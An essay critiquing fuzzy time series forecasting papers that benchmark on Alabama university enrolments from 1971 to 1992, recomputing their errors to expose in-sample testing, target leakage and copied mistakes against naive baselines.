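# Small benchmark series in forecasting: why university enrolment data cannot show that one method is better than another

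## The enrolment series and how methods are compared on it

In forecasting research, a benchmark series is a set of past observations that many researchers use to compare the errors of different methods. One of the smallest in regular use is the University of Alabama's yearly enrolment from 1971 to 1992, which has 22 values. Researchers have tried dozens of methods on it since the early 1990s. Most of these are fuzzy time series methods, which sort past values into overlapping labelled ranges, such as "many" and "too many", and forecast from rules about which range follows which.

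The typical paper claims that its new method forecasts better than the older ones, and its evidence is a lower average error on these enrolments. Taken at face value, the claim is about figures nobody has seen yet. Whether an average error can support it depends on how that error is calculated, because "forecast" has an unusual sense in this literature.

### The data and their first use

The table below comes from *Forecasting enrollments based on fuzzy time series* (Chen, 1996), whose method later authors still use for comparison. Chen took the enrolment figures from a 1994 article by Qiang Song and Brad Chissom, who introduced fuzzy time series. The two right-hand columns show the label Chen's method assigns to each year and the forecast it produces.

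| Year | Students | Label | Chen's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,055 | A1 | – |
| 1972 | 13,563 | A1 | 14,000 |
| 1973 | 13,867 | A1 | 14,000 |
| 1974 | 14,696 | A2 | 14,000 |
| 1975 | 15,460 | A3 | 15,500 |
| 1976 | 15,311 | A3 | 16,000 |
| 1977 | 15,603 | A3 | 16,000 |
| 1978 | 15,861 | A3 | 16,000 |
| 1979 | 16,807 | A4 | 16,000 |
| 1980 | 16,919 | A4 | 16,833 |
| 1981 | 16,388 | A4 | 16,833 |
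| 1982 | 15,433 | A3 | 16,833 |
| 1983 | 15,497 | A3 | 16,000 |
| 1984 | 15,145 | A3 | 16,000 |
| 1985 | 15,163 | A3 | 16,000 |
| 1986 | 15,984 | A3 | 16,000 |
| 1987 | 16,859 | A4 | 16,000 |
| 1988 | 18,150 | A6 | 16,833 |
| 1989 | 18,970 | A6 | 19,000 |
| 1990 | 19,328 | A7 | 19,000 |
| 1991 | 19,337 | A7 | 19,000 |
| 1992 | 18,876 | A6 | 19,000 |

Enrolment rose in 16 of the 21 year-to-year intervals. It reached a first peak in 1980, dipped in the mid-1980s and then climbed steeply. The largest one-year change was a gain of 1,291 students in 1988.

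The first paper to use fuzzy time series for Alabama-style enrolment forecasting seems to be a conference paper for education researchers, *Forecasting Enrollments with Fuzzy Time Series* (Song and Chissom, 1991). Song and Chissom forecast a university's enrolment, mostly for the years 1972 to 1990, and compared the results with those of linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. They already concluded in this paper that the fuzzy method was superior.

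Song and Chissom developed the theory mainly to handle observations that aren't numbers, not to outperform other forecasting methods. In *Fuzzy time series and its models* (1993) they defined a fuzzy time series as a process whose observations are "linguistic values", meaning words. Chen repeats two of their examples. One is the weather at some place in North America, which people describe from day to day as "good", "very good" or "quite cold". The other is a person's mood. Ordinary forecasting methods can't use such observations because they need numbers to average or to fit a line through.

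Student counts are already numbers, so to apply their theory Song and Chissom had to turn exact figures into words, forecast in words, and turn the result back into a figure. They did this in two journal articles, published in 1993 and 1994, which used the enrolments to illustrate the procedure. The enrolments work well as an illustration because a reader can follow every conversion by hand. An illustration does not require a long or typical series, and success on this one would be little evidence that the method can forecast moods or weather from verbal reports.

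### Chen's method, step by step

Song and Chissom's procedure was laborious. For each rule they built a seven-by-seven grid of numbers. They merged the grids by keeping the largest entry in each cell, then combined the current year's label with the merged grid by taking minima and then maxima (max–min composition). Chen replaced these steps with simple averaging.

The method starts from the range of the data, which runs from 13,055 to 19,337 students. Chen subtracts 55 from the minimum and adds 663 to the maximum to get round limits of 13,000 and 20,000, then divides the range between them into seven intervals of 1,000 students, labelled u1 to u7.

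Each interval then gets a fuzzy set, which is a set that a value can belong to partly, with a degree between 0 and 1. The set A3, which stands for "many", has degree 1 in the interval from 15,000 to 16,000, degree 0.5 in the intervals on either side, and 0 everywhere else. The other sets, from A1 ("not many") to A7 ("too many many"), follow the same pattern. Each year takes the label of the set to which its enrolment belongs most strongly. Since each set peaks in its own interval, the label depends only on which 1,000-student interval the enrolment falls in, and the degrees of 0.5 have no further effect on the arithmetic.

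Next come the rules. Chen goes through the series and notes which label follows which. After A3 came A3 again, or A4, and so the method has the rules A3 → A3 and A3 → A4. A repeated rule counts only once. For the forecast, the method takes the midpoints of all the intervals that have followed the current label and averages them. Here is the whole forecasting system that results, with the number of year-to-year steps in the data behind each line:

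| Label this year | Labels seen the year after | Steps in the data | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A1, A2 | 3 | 14,000 |
| A2 | A3 | 1 | 15,500 |
| A3 | A3, A4 | 9 | 16,000 |
| A4 | A3, A4, A6 | 4 | 16,833 |
| A6 | A6, A7 | 2 | 19,000 |
| A7 | A6, A7 | 2 | 19,000 |

No enrolment lies between 17,000 and 18,000, so A5 has no rules. When a label has no rules, Chen forecasts the midpoint of its interval.

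Enrolment in 1975 was 15,460, which falls in A3. The rules for A3 lead to A3 and A4, whose intervals have midpoints of 15,500 and 16,500, so the forecast for 1976 is their average, 16,000. The actual figure was 15,311, which makes the forecast too high by 689 students. Because a repeated transition counts only once, the two outcomes get equal weight, even though the series moved from A3 to A3 seven times and from A3 to A4 only twice. The method forecasts 16,000 after every A3 year.

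The rules in the second table come from all 22 years, and the forecasts in the first table are for those same years. This can make the method look more accurate than it is, as the forecast for 1975 shows. Only 1974 has the label A2, so the rule A2 → A3 comes entirely from the move from 1974 to 1975. Chen's method uses that rule to "forecast" 15,500 for 1975, within 40 students of the truth. Someone who applied the method at the end of 1974, with the same intervals, would have had no rule for A2 and would have used its midpoint, 14,500, which is off by 960.

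Hindsight does not improve the forecast for every year. At the end of 1975 nobody had yet seen what follows A3, and the fallback of 15,500 would have missed the 1976 figure by only 189. The published forecast of 16,000 missed it by 689, because the rule behind it comes from the later jumps of 1979 and 1987. Whether hindsight helps or hurts, nobody could have produced the published forecast at the time. The limits of the range also rely on later data, since the upper one depends on the peak of 1991.

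The early work may contain one exception. None of the ten rules that Chen reproduces from Song and Chissom's 1993 article starts from A7, a label that enrolment first reached in 1990. The rules therefore appear to use no data after 1990, so Song and Chissom's figure of 19,000 for 1991 (the actual count was 19,337) may be a real forecast, though only for a single year.

### Measures of error

Two measures dominate the comparisons. Write A for the actual enrolment in a year, F for the forecast and n for the number of years with a forecast. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences:

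MSE = (1/n) × Σ (A − F)²

The average percentage error divides each miss by that year's enrolment, ignoring its sign, and averages the results:

average percentage error = (100/n) × Σ |A − F| / A

The squared error for 1976 is 689², or 474,721, and the percentage error is 4.5 per cent. Over the 21 years from 1972 to 1992, Chen's forecasts have a mean squared error (MSE) of 407,507 and an average percentage error of 3.11 per cent. The MSE is in squared students, which are hard to interpret, so some authors report its square root, about 638 students. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight, and two years, 1982 and 1988, account for 43 per cent of Chen's total squared error.

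Some papers give a different figure for this method, 3.23 per cent. Chen computed that figure in a robustness test, after raising the enrolments of 1974, 1978, 1985 and 1990 by 5 per cent to imitate inaccurate records.

An error of 638 students is hard to judge without a baseline. The usual baseline in forecasting is the naive forecast, which assumes that next year's value will equal this year's and needs no labels or rules. For 1976 it gives 15,460, which is off by 149, and over the whole period its MSE is about 387,800, slightly lower than Chen's. Fuzzy time series papers seldom include it in their comparison tables.

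### Which data the error comes from

A forecast error is in-sample if the method's rules or settings came from the same data, and out-of-sample if the data played no part in building or choosing the method. All of Chen's errors in the table above are in-sample. Only forecasting out of sample resembles the situation of a university planner, who cannot draw rules from next year's figure.

To get an out-of-sample error, researchers divide their data into training, validation and test data. The method learns its rules from the training data. Most methods also have settings, such as the number of intervals or how many past years a rule takes into account, and researchers use the validation data to choose between the alternatives. They don't use the test data until the method is final. A researcher who tries twenty interval widths and keeps the one with the lowest error on the validation data has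 fitted the method to those values, even if no rule came from them, so an error on validation data is still in-sample in the sense used here.

With a time series, the test years also have to come after the training years. If the series is short, a researcher can use rolling-origin evaluation, which means forecasting from successive dates, each time using only the data available by then. The calculation for 1975 above, with its error of 960, is one step of such an evaluation, except that its intervals came from the full series.

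Some work on closely related problems does divide the data into training and test sets. *Prediction of university enrollment using computational intelligence* compares the training and test performance of neural networks, a neuro-fuzzy system and a fuzzy time series model on enrolments at Georgia Southern University from 1924 to 2012. *A hybrid fuzzy–ensemble method for time series forecasting* describes searching for settings on the training data alone, then evaluating the method on thirteen series from finance, industry and the environment. The Alabama figures are occasionally used in this way too. In *Modified Weighted for Enrollment Forecasting Based on Fuzzy Time Series*, Lee, Efendi and Ismail used them together with enrolments at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia "as data sets for training and testing".

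More commonly, researchers use all 22 values both to build a method and to test it. Jain, Mathpal and colleagues (2018), in *A Unique Computational Method for Constructing Intervals in Fuzzy Time Series Forecasting*, set their intervals from the mean and standard deviation of the complete series (16,194 and 1,816 students) and then measured their errors on the same series. Their table includes a forecast for 1971, the first year, although there is no earlier year to forecast from.

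### A table that gains a column

A table in Chen's paper lists Song and Chissom's forecasts beside the new ones. The two are identical in 16 of the 20 years that both cover. The match supports Chen's argument that averaging gives nearly the same results as the matrix procedure with much less computation. Chen made the stronger claim of a smaller average error only for the robustness test.

Later authors kept the table but used it to compare methods. *Fuzzy Time Series Forecasting Using Percentage Change as the Universe of Discourse*, published by Stevenson and Porter in 2009, lists the forecasts of nine earlier methods year by year, with the paper's own in the last column and the errors along the bottom. The MSE is 423,027 for Song and Chissom's method of 1993 and 407,507 for Chen's. It falls to 321,418 for a 1998 method by Hwang, Chen and Lee, to 226,611 for one by Huarng, and to 86,694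 for a second method of Chen's, from 2002. The lowest earlier figure is 41,426, for a method that Jilani, Burney and Ardil published in 2007, and Stevenson and Porter's own is 21,575. Song and Chissom's second method, of 1994, interrupts the decline with an MSE of 775,687, but the bottom row still makes it look as if the field had cut its error by some 95 per cent in sixteen years.

Finer intervals explain part of the fall in error. Stevenson and Porter sorted the 21 yearly percentage changes into seven intervals, then split the most crowded interval into four, the next into three and the third into two. *A Hybrid Fuzzy Time Series Forecasting Model with 4253HT Smoother* (Nik Badrul Alam, Ramli and colleagues, 2022) uses 31 intervals, each 200 students wide, for 22 values. When intervals are that narrow, most labels have only one successor in the data, as is the case for 11 of the model's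 16 groups of rules. A rule with one successor forecasts that successor rather than an average of several, and in the years used to build the rules, that successor is usually the very value being forecast. Narrower intervals therefore reduce the in-sample error whether or not the rules would hold in 1993.

*The Set of Fuzzy Time Series Forecasting Models Based on the Ordered Difference Rate*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues, reported an MSE of exactly 0 in 2017. Its two columns of forecasts match the actual enrolments in every year, 1971 included. Its tables also reprint ten earlier methods, seven of them from 2014 papers by an overlapping group of authors, and one of those seven already has an MSE of 1. Yin, Wang and colleagues wrote that "the history of unsatisfactory prediction accuracy of fuzzy time series forecasting models is terminated". They had proved that the model's output for any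 year converges on that year's actual figure as two parameters approach zero, and they set the parameters to 0.00003 and 0.00004.

Stevenson and Porter leave the question of "how well these methods predict future enrollments" to further work, and Yin and colleagues likewise plan to look next for models that can predict "the unknown data". This is startling to an outsider, since forecasting ordinarily means predicting unknown data, but it follows naturally from the literature's practice of treating the table as the test.

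Copying results from earlier papers can lead to comparing averages over different years. The 2002 method in Stevenson and Porter's table needs several past years before it can make its first forecast, so its column begins in 1974 and its MSE is an average over 19 years, while Chen's covers 21. Jain and colleagues start the earlier methods' columns in 1974 and give Chen's MSE as 439,421. Chen's forecasts are the same, but leaving out 1972 and 1973, when their errors were fairly small, raises the average.

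Authors also choose which earlier results to include in their comparisons. Nik Badrul Alam and colleagues reported an MSE of 88,036 and compared it with Chen's 407,507 and with 145,949 and 130,282 for two more recent methods. Their error is much lower than all three, but it is slightly higher than the 86,694 from 2002 and far higher than the 21,575 from 2009, let alone zero. I would not treat the lower figures as strong evidence of forecasting skill, but by the literature's own standard, the paper's improvement depends on which methods it lists.

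### Why the series persists

Researchers use the enrolment series partly because it is convenient. The whole data set fits in one column, and because earlier authors printed their forecasts, a newcomer can compare a method with nine others without programming any of them. Researchers also use the series because others have used it before. Nik Badrul Alam and colleagues explain that they use the data to see the improvement, because researchers have "extensively used" it since 1993. Jain and colleagues call the enrolments a "benchmark problem" and compare their results with those of other methods "to state its supremacy". The series is also used outside education research. Noori and Bonakdari, whose paper is in a water-engineering library, tested a weighted fuzzy method on it "as a benchmark time series data".

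Some authors have done more than copy published figures. *A novel method of fuzzy time series forecasting* (2020) added four series of daily closing prices from the Taiwan stock exchange, and its authors programmed all four rival methods themselves, which removes the risks of copied figures and mismatched years. Jasim, Jasim Salim and Ibraheem (2012), in *A Novel Algorithm to Forecast Enrollment Based on Fuzzy Time Series*, used a longer run of Alabama enrolments, from 1948 to 2009. Most papers still stop at 1992, although the University of Alabama, in *UA’s Record Enrollment Growth Reinforces In-State Investment, Academic Excellence* (2025), reported 42,360 students for autumn 2025, more than twice the upper limit of Chen's range.

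The methods have become more elaborate. *A hybrid time series forecasting method based on neutrosophic logic with applications in financial issues* uses an extension of fuzzy logic and reports that performance depends heavily on the choice of range and intervals. It uses three optimisation algorithms to search for good ones and validates the result on data sets that include the Alabama enrolments. Shafi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *An improved fuzzy time series forecasting model based on hesitant fuzzy sets*, combined several ways of assigning degrees of membership, applied the method to the Alabama enrolments and to cancer rates in India, and found it "more effective and accurate" than other fuzzy methods. Newcomers also learn the field from the enrolment figures. The online tutorial *Fuzzy Time Series in R & Python*, for example, works through the 1971–1992 series.

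On the enrolment series, fuzzy methods are mostly compared with other fuzzy methods. Vakayil (2025), in *Fuzzy Time Series Methods for Forecasting*, a thesis from a Swiss university of applied sciences, observes that such methods "lack systematic comparison" with modern neural and linear approaches across varied settings. A paper can therefore present the latest of many improvements to fuzzy methods without showing that fuzzy methods in general forecast better than any other kind.

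Lai's *Fuzzy time series forecasting based on hedge algebra* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison using yearly enrolment at another institution, Nam Dinh College of Education, a Vietnamese teacher-training college. Lai sets the intervals with hedge algebras, a mathematical way of ordering words and their modifiers, such as "large" and "very large". The paper reports that the new model "significantly outperforms" conventional fuzzy time series models, including Chen's 1996 model, on root mean squared error and average percentage error.

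## What the published errors measure when they are recomputed

Stevenson and Porter printed every yearly forecast in their comparison table, so readers can check the errors and add other forecasts. The first to add is the naive forecast, whose error each year is that year's change in enrolment: 508 students in 1972, 304 in 1973, and so on to a fall of 461 in 1992. The squares of these 21 changes add up to 8,144,729, so the MSE is 387,844, compared with 407,507 for Chen's 1996 method.

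### Simple forecasts that the table leaves out

Song and Chissom's 1993 method also does worse than the naive forecast. It covers only the 20 years from 1972 to 1991, and its MSE for those years is 423,027, compared with 396,610 for the naive forecast. The method's MSE is slightly uncertain because Stevenson and Porter's table gives its 1982 forecast as 16,789, while Chen's gives 16,709. Using Chen's number would lower the MSE to 412,499, which is still higher than the naive forecast's.

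Chen's forecast and the naive forecast are about equally accurate, and which one ranks higher depends on the measure. Chen's is closer in 13 of the 21 years. It has the higher MSE only because of 1982, when it misses by 1,400 students and the naive forecast misses by 955. Its average percentage error is slightly lower, at 3.11 per cent against 3.13, but leaving out 1992 reverses the order, to 3.23 against 3.16. It would be fair to call this a tie, although Chen's forecast uses much more information, because it alone draws on later enrolments.

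The naive baseline can also be fitted to the data it is tested on. Enrolment rose by 5,821 students between 1971 and 1992, an average of 277 a year. Adding 277 to each naive forecast lowers the MSE from 387,844 to 311,010, a reduction equal to the square of the average rise. Like Chen's, this is an in-sample error, but it comes from fitting one number rather than a set of six rules.

Even without hindsight, adding the average rise gives a lower error than Chen's method. If a forecaster adds the average of the rises seen so far to the previous year's enrolment, beginning in 1973 with the single rise of 508, the MSE for 1973 to 1992 is 361,934. Chen's method, which uses hindsight, has an MSE of 418,334 over the same 20 years.

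Alabama's enrolment also tended to keep moving in the same direction as the year before. A forecaster could use this by adding half of the latest change to the latest count. For 1988 this gives 16,859 plus half of 875, or about 17,297, against an actual figure of 18,150. From 1973 to 1992 this rule has an MSE of 249,511. The choice of one half relies on having seen the whole series, so this MSE makes the rule look somewhat more accurate than it is. ARIMA(1,1,0), a standard statistical model, does much the same thing but estimates the fraction from the data.

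The same tendency explains the best of the early fuzzy results. The 1998 method of Hwang, Chen and Lee has an MSE of 321,418 over 1976 to 1992, which beats the simplest baseline, the naive forecast, at 383,724. Each of its forecasts equals the previous year's enrolment plus or minus a multiple of 200 students, and the multiple roughly follows the previous year's change. After the rise of 1,291 in 1988, for example, the method adds 1,000. Nothing in the forecasts suggests that they use data from the year being predicted. This looks like a real forecasting idea, but the half-change rule applies it more simply and has an MSE of 259,249 over the same years.

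The first claim that fuzzy time series forecast better than another method looks weak. In their 1991 conference paper, Song and Chissom compared their method with linear regression. A straight line fitted to the 22 enrolments has an in-sample MSE of about 822,000, more than twice that of the naive forecast, because it misses both the peak of 1980 and the dip that followed. If their regression was a line of this kind, almost any method would have beaten it.

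Better comparisons were available as early as 1994, when Sullivan and Woodall compared Song and Chissom's models with autoregressive and Markov models. An autoregressive model forecasts a value from a weighted sum of earlier values. A Markov model, here, keeps the labels but replaces the fuzzy rules with probabilities of moving from one label to another. Neither kind of model appears in the table that Stevenson and Porter compiled.

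The simplest version of the Markov idea keeps Chen's labels but weights each possible next label by how often it followed the current one. After an A3 year, Chen's equal weights give a forecast of 16,000, while weights of seven to two, which match the actual counts, give 15,722. Using such weights in every rule lowers the in-sample MSE over 1972 to 1992 from 407,507 to about 397,500. This is a slight improvement on Chen's fuzzy rules, but both methods are less accurate than the naive forecast. The calculation is not a reconstruction of Sullivan and Woodall's own model.

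### Averages over different years, and copied figures

The columns in Stevenson and Porter's table start in different years, from 1971 to 1976, and one of them stops in 1991. The choice of years changes the errors enough to matter. The same naive forecasts have an MSE of 383,724 if the average starts in 1976 and 410,224 if it starts in 1974.

The choice of years more than doubles the error of one of the fuzzy methods. Both of Jilani, Burney and Ardil's columns in the table contain a "forecast" for 1971, the first year of the series. The weaker one has a published MSE of 227,194, about the same as Huarng's 226,611 and far above the 86,694 of Chen's 2002 method. Nearly two thirds of its squared error comes from 1971, 1972 and 1973, which Chen's 2002 column doesn't cover. Over the years that both cover, its printed forecasts have an MSE of about 95,600, which is close to that of Chen's method.

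Copying has also introduced mistakes. Hwang, Chen and Lee's forecast for 1992 appears in the table as 15,837. That would be an error of more than 3,000 students, which could not fit the MSE printed below it. A forecast of 19,537 fits exactly. For the better of the two methods by Jilani and co-authors, Stevenson and Porter print 15,737 for both 1982 and 1983, while Jasim and colleagues print 15,373. The published MSE fits 15,373 much better, but Yin and colleagues still reprinted 15,737 eight years later. None of these mistakes changes the ranking, but they show that later authors copied columns of numbers without recalculating them.

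### Rounding error in place of forecast error

The simple baselines can account for MSEs down to about 250,000, but they come nowhere near Chen's 86,694 from 2002 or the lower figures that followed. An MSE of 86,694 means a typical miss of 294 students, less than half the series' typical yearly change, which would be impressive if the forecasts were real.

All the forecasts in the 2002 column end in 500 because they are midpoints of Chen's original intervals, which are each 1,000 students wide. In all 19 years from 1974 to 1992, the forecast is the midpoint of the interval that contains the actual enrolment. For example, enrolment was 18,150 in 1988 and 18,970 in 1989. Both figures lie between 18,000 and 19,000, and both forecasts are 18,500. The forecast falls in the correct interval even in 1988, when enrolment jumped over an entire interval that it had never been in before.

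The 2002 method works by memorising the series. The 1996 method takes one label and averages everything that has followed it. The 2002 method uses several past labels in a row, which is what "high-order" means in this literature. If the same run of labels has had two different successors, the method goes further back until the two histories differ.

For the 1988 forecast, the three preceding labels are A3, A3 and A4. The same three labels came before 1980, when enrolment stayed in A4, so the method has to use earlier years to distinguish the two cases. The fourth and fifth years back also match. The sixth differs, with A2 before 1980 and A3 before 1988. The resulting rule applies to no year in the data except 1988, and it gives A6 because enrolment in 1988 was in A6.

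A forecaster working at the time could hardly have used such rules. In 14 of the 19 years, the three labels before the forecast had never occurred in that order before, so there was no three-year rule to apply. In 1988, one of the five exceptions, the only precedent was from 1980 and gave a forecast of 16,500 students, 1,650 below the actual figure.

Once every forecast is the midpoint of the correct interval, the only error left is the distance from that midpoint to the actual value. This is rounding error, and its size depends on the width of the interval. If the values lie evenly across an interval of width w, their distance from the midpoint ranges from −w/2 to w/2, and the average of its square is

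(1/w) × ∫ x² dx, taken from −w/2 to w/2, which equals w²/12.

For a width of 1,000 students this comes to 83,333. The published MSE of 86,694 is slightly different because 19 values don't spread out exactly evenly. This MSE measures how coarse the intervals are. It would have been about the same if the enrolments had varied at random between 13,000 and 20,000, as long as the method could still distinguish every history.

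The MSE is 89,093 with two past years, 86,694 with three, 89,376 with four and 94,539 with five, but these differences come only from which years are averaged. The forecasts are the same midpoints in all four cases. Using more past years only delays the first forecast, so each average leaves out one more early year. The MSE is lower with three than with two because the average drops 1973, when enrolment was 367 students from its midpoint. It rises with four because the average also drops 1974, when enrolment was only 196 from its midpoint.

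If the error is rounding error, anyone can reduce it by making the intervals narrower. Halving the width divides the expected MSE by four. Chen and Hsu reported an MSE of 5,353 for a 2004 method, which is what rounding would produce with intervals about 250 students wide. Later authors have used search algorithms to choose the intervals, and these can narrow them automatically.

Jasim and colleagues took this furthest. Their longer series, from 1948 to 2009, has 62 enrolments. They divided the range from 5,000 to 28,000 students into intervals of 100 and counted 229 intervals, so at least 167 are empty. Rounding each enrolment to the midpoint of its interval should give an MSE of about 100²/12, or 833. They report 699 and list it beside Chen and Hsu's 5,353, Jilani and co-authors' 41,426 and Huarng's 226,611 as evidence of higher accuracy.

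The error of 699 is slightly lower than we would expect from rounding to midpoints, perhaps partly because the method sometimes places the forecast a quarter or three quarters of the way along the interval instead. For 1986, for example, it forecast 15,975, and enrolment was 15,984.

The MSE of 699 also covers only the years from 1972 to 1992. Over all 61 forecasts that Jasim and colleagues print, the MSE is about 3,105, and a single year, 1999, accounts for 77 per cent of the total squared error. Without 1999 the MSE is about 712, close to the figure for the shorter period. Enrolment in 1999 was 18,267, which belongs in the 133rd interval, from 18,200 to 18,300, but their table of labels puts it in the 137th by mistake. The forecast for 1999 is 18,650, the midpoint of the 137th interval. A forecast made from the figures up to 1998 could not have reproduced that mistake, so the method takes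 the label of the year being forecast and turns it back into a number.

### The value to be forecast as an input

The 1999 slip is an example of target leakage, in which a forecast uses the value to be forecast or information derived from it. Memorising is a slightly different fault. Chen's high-order method builds its rules from the answers, but a user can still apply those rules to a new year, though the results may be poor. With outright leakage there may be no forecast to test, because the calculation cannot start until the answer is known.

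The formulas of Jasim and colleagues contain the leak openly. To decide where in the interval the forecast for year n should lie, they compute a quantity Y:

Y = (enrolment in year n − enrolment in year n−1) − (enrolment in year n−1 − enrolment in year n−2)

The first term is the enrolment that the method is supposed to forecast.

In other cases the leak shows up only in the results. Huarng's column in Stevenson and Porter's table matches a modified version of Chen's 1996 rules in all 21 years. If enrolment is about to rise, this version ignores any successor label below the current one, and if enrolment is about to fall, it ignores any above. The forecast is the average of the remaining midpoints. In 1979, for example, the label was A4, which can lead to A3, A4 or A6. Enrolment rose in 1980, so A3 drops out, and the average of 16,500 and 18,500 gives Huarng's forecast of 17,500. In 1981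 the label was again A4, but enrolment fell in 1982, so A6 drops out and the forecast is 16,000.

A planner might have good outside reasons to expect a rise or a fall, such as a change in fees or in the number of school leavers, and could then legitimately use this recipe. But the planner would sometimes be wrong about the direction, whereas Huarng's published forecasts always rely on the correct one. Knowing the direction also reduces the error a great deal. Enrolment changed by an average of 510 students a year, ignoring the sign. A naive forecaster who knew the direction in advance could add 510 to the previous year's enrolment before every rise and subtract 510 before every fall, which would give an MSE of about 127,400, compared with Huarng's 226,611. The improvement over Chen's method therefore comes from knowing the direction, and the fuzzy rules are a poor way to use that information.

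Stevenson and Porter put more of the answer into the forecast. Their method has three steps, and the year 1982 shows all of them. Enrolment fell from 16,388 to 15,433, a change of −5.83 per cent. They first assign the year to the fuzzy set X1, which covers changes between −6 and −4 per cent. Then they turn the set back into a percentage by means of a weighted average of its own midpoint and that of its neighbour X2. The average is a harmonic one, which means that it works with the reciprocals of the numbers:

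1.5 / (1/(−5) + 0.5/(−3.5)) = −4.375 per cent

Finally they apply this percentage to the enrolment of 1981, and 16,388 × 0.95625 gives a forecast of 15,671. (Their printed list of intervals would put the midpoint of X2 at −3, but only −3.5 reproduces their results.)

Stevenson and Porter's forecast for 1982 is 238 students too high, while the naive forecast missed by 955 and Chen's by 1,400. Their error is smaller, but their method started from the 1982 fall, the sharpest in the series, instead of predicting it. Nobody could have assigned 1982 to X1 at the end of 1981, because that requires the enrolment for 1982. Unlike Chen's method, theirs has no rules about which label follows which that could be used instead. To forecast 1993 with it, a user would first have to supply the percentage change for 1993.

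Even with this information the method makes one large mistake. In 1976 enrolment fell by 0.96 per cent, and the year went into the set for changes between −2 and 0. The neighbouring sets lie on either side of zero, with midpoints of −2.5 and 0.25, and a harmonic average behaves badly when its numbers have different signs:

2 / (0.5/(−2.5) + 1/(−1) + 0.5/0.25) = 2.5 per cent

The method thus places the year among the small falls and then forecasts a rise. Its forecast of 15,847 is 536 students too high, and this one year accounts for 63 per cent of the method's total squared error. If the authors had been testing forecasts, an error like this would probably have led them to recheck the formula. But the method's MSE of 21,575 was already the lowest in the table, so nothing forced them to do so.

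Stevenson and Porter took the averaging formula, including its leak, from Jilani, Burney and Ardil. In the weaker of the two columns by those authors, every year with between 15,000 and 16,000 students has the same forecast, 15,606, regardless of the previous year's enrolment. The forecast depends only on the label of the year being forecast, so the column can start in 1971 without data from an earlier year.

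The zero error of Yin and colleagues is the end point of the same development. They sort the yearly rates of change by size and give each year its own rate, mixed with a little of the neighbouring ones in the sorted list. Two parameters set the size of the mixture. As they shrink towards zero, only the year's own rate is left, and the forecast for 1982 becomes

16,388 × (1 − 955/16,388) = 15,433.

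Last year's value multiplied by one plus the rate of change since last year equals this year's value. This is an identity, so it holds for any series, whether of enrolments, share prices or random numbers. The theorem that the forecasts converge on the data is correct, but it would also hold for a series that nobody could forecast.

Seen this way, the fall in published errors follows the amount of information about the target year that enters each forecast:

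| Method | Years in the average | What enters the forecast about the year itself | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1972–1992 | Nothing | 387,844 |
| Chen, 1996 | 1972–1992 | Its label, as one of several behind a rule | 407,507 |
| Huarng | 1972–1992 | Whether enrolment rises or falls | 226,611 |
| Chen, 2002 | 1974–1992 | Its 1,000-student interval, through a rule that fits no other year | 86,694 |
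| Stevenson and Porter | 1972–1992 | The range in which its percentage change lies | 21,575 |
| Jasim and colleagues | 1972–1992 | Its 100-student interval and its change in trend | 699 |
| Yin and colleagues | 1971–1992 | Its exact rate of change | 0 |

This pattern means that the low errors are no evidence in favour of the later methods. It doesn't prove that they forecast worse than the earlier ones, because a method with a leak might still contain a good idea, and someone could remove the leak and test what remains.

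### Illustration or evidence

Defenders of this literature can point out that the enrolments only illustrate a procedure, and the authors often use the word "illustrate" themselves. Chen used the enrolments "to illustrate the forecasting process", and his main argument was that his arithmetic is simpler than max–min composition. That argument doesn't depend on the enrolments being representative, and nothing above refutes it.

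But Chen also writes in the abstract that the method "can make good forecasts of the university enrollments", which is a claim about accuracy. Stevenson and Porter use the figures "to illustrate our proposed method", then write in the next sentence that the "proposed method results in better forecasting accuracy than existing models." Jasim and colleagues also start with an illustration and finish by reporting a higher accuracy rate than the existing methods. An author can illustrate a method without a table comparing its errors with those of other methods. An author who ranks methods by those errors is using the series as evidence, so the series has to meet the standards for evidence.

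In-sample errors are common in statistics, but they don't give a fair comparison here because the methods don't all have the same advantage. Regression studies do report how closely a line fits the data behind it. Statisticians who compare such fits, however, usually allow for how flexible each model is, since a model with enough adjustable parts can fit anything. The fuzzy comparisons make no such allowance, although the number of intervals has gone from seven to 229. The methods also use different information. Chen's 1996 rules have to give the same forecast after every A3 year, however different the outcomes were, while Stevenson and Porter's method uses new information about the outcome each year. It contains no forecasting rule, so its errors don't measure how closely a rule fits the data.

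Some researchers have raised similar objections. The conference paper *Modeling principles in fuzzy time series forecasting* (2012) finds "fundamental drawbacks" in the existing work and discusses its "common mistakes", including the choice of the initial intervals. Duru and Butler (2017), in *Modeling and Forecasting with Fuzzy Time Series and Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that people usually think of fuzzy time series and neural networks as exempt from requirements that apply to conventional methods. One such requirement is post-sample control, which means checking a method on data from after the period used to build it. They argue that these checks are necessary and improve accuracy. They also offer their paper as a guide to "eliminating unethical empirical settings in the forecasting studies", which is stronger language than the recomputed errors require. The leaks are visible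 only because most of the papers above print their formulas and yearly forecasts in full.

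## Tests on years the methods had not seen

Chen's 1996 method avoids the worst of these faults. Its rules need only the current year's label, so a user can apply them to years that were not used to make them. The data for such a test have been available since 2012, when Jasim and colleagues published Alabama's enrolment for every year from 1948 to 2009, including seventeen years after the benchmark ends. How much a test on those seventeen years can show depends on how the tester keeps the later data away from the method.

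### Ways of holding data back

Every out-of-sample test has a forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecaster may use. A fixed origin stays the same for every forecast. For example, a forecaster might use the data available at the end of 1992 to forecast every year up to 2004. A rolling origin moves forward each year, so the forecast for 1994 can use the 1993 figure.

A fixed origin makes the result depend heavily on one date. Alabama lost 989 students in 1996, so a naive forecast for 2004 misses by 1,951 students if the origin is 1995 and by 2,940 if it is 1996. Tashman (2000), which later guides still cite, concluded that rolling origins and multiple test periods make a test on a single series more reliable. It also recommended recalibration, which means re-estimating the method at each origin instead of applying old rules to new values.

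A researcher who recalibrates has to decide how far back the training data should go. An expanding window keeps every year from the start of the series. A sliding window has a fixed length and drops the oldest year each time it adds a new one, which makes sense if the distant past no longer resembles the present. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of when combining forecasts is worthwhile, most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series. The enrolment series has only 22 values, so dropping years would leave little data for training.

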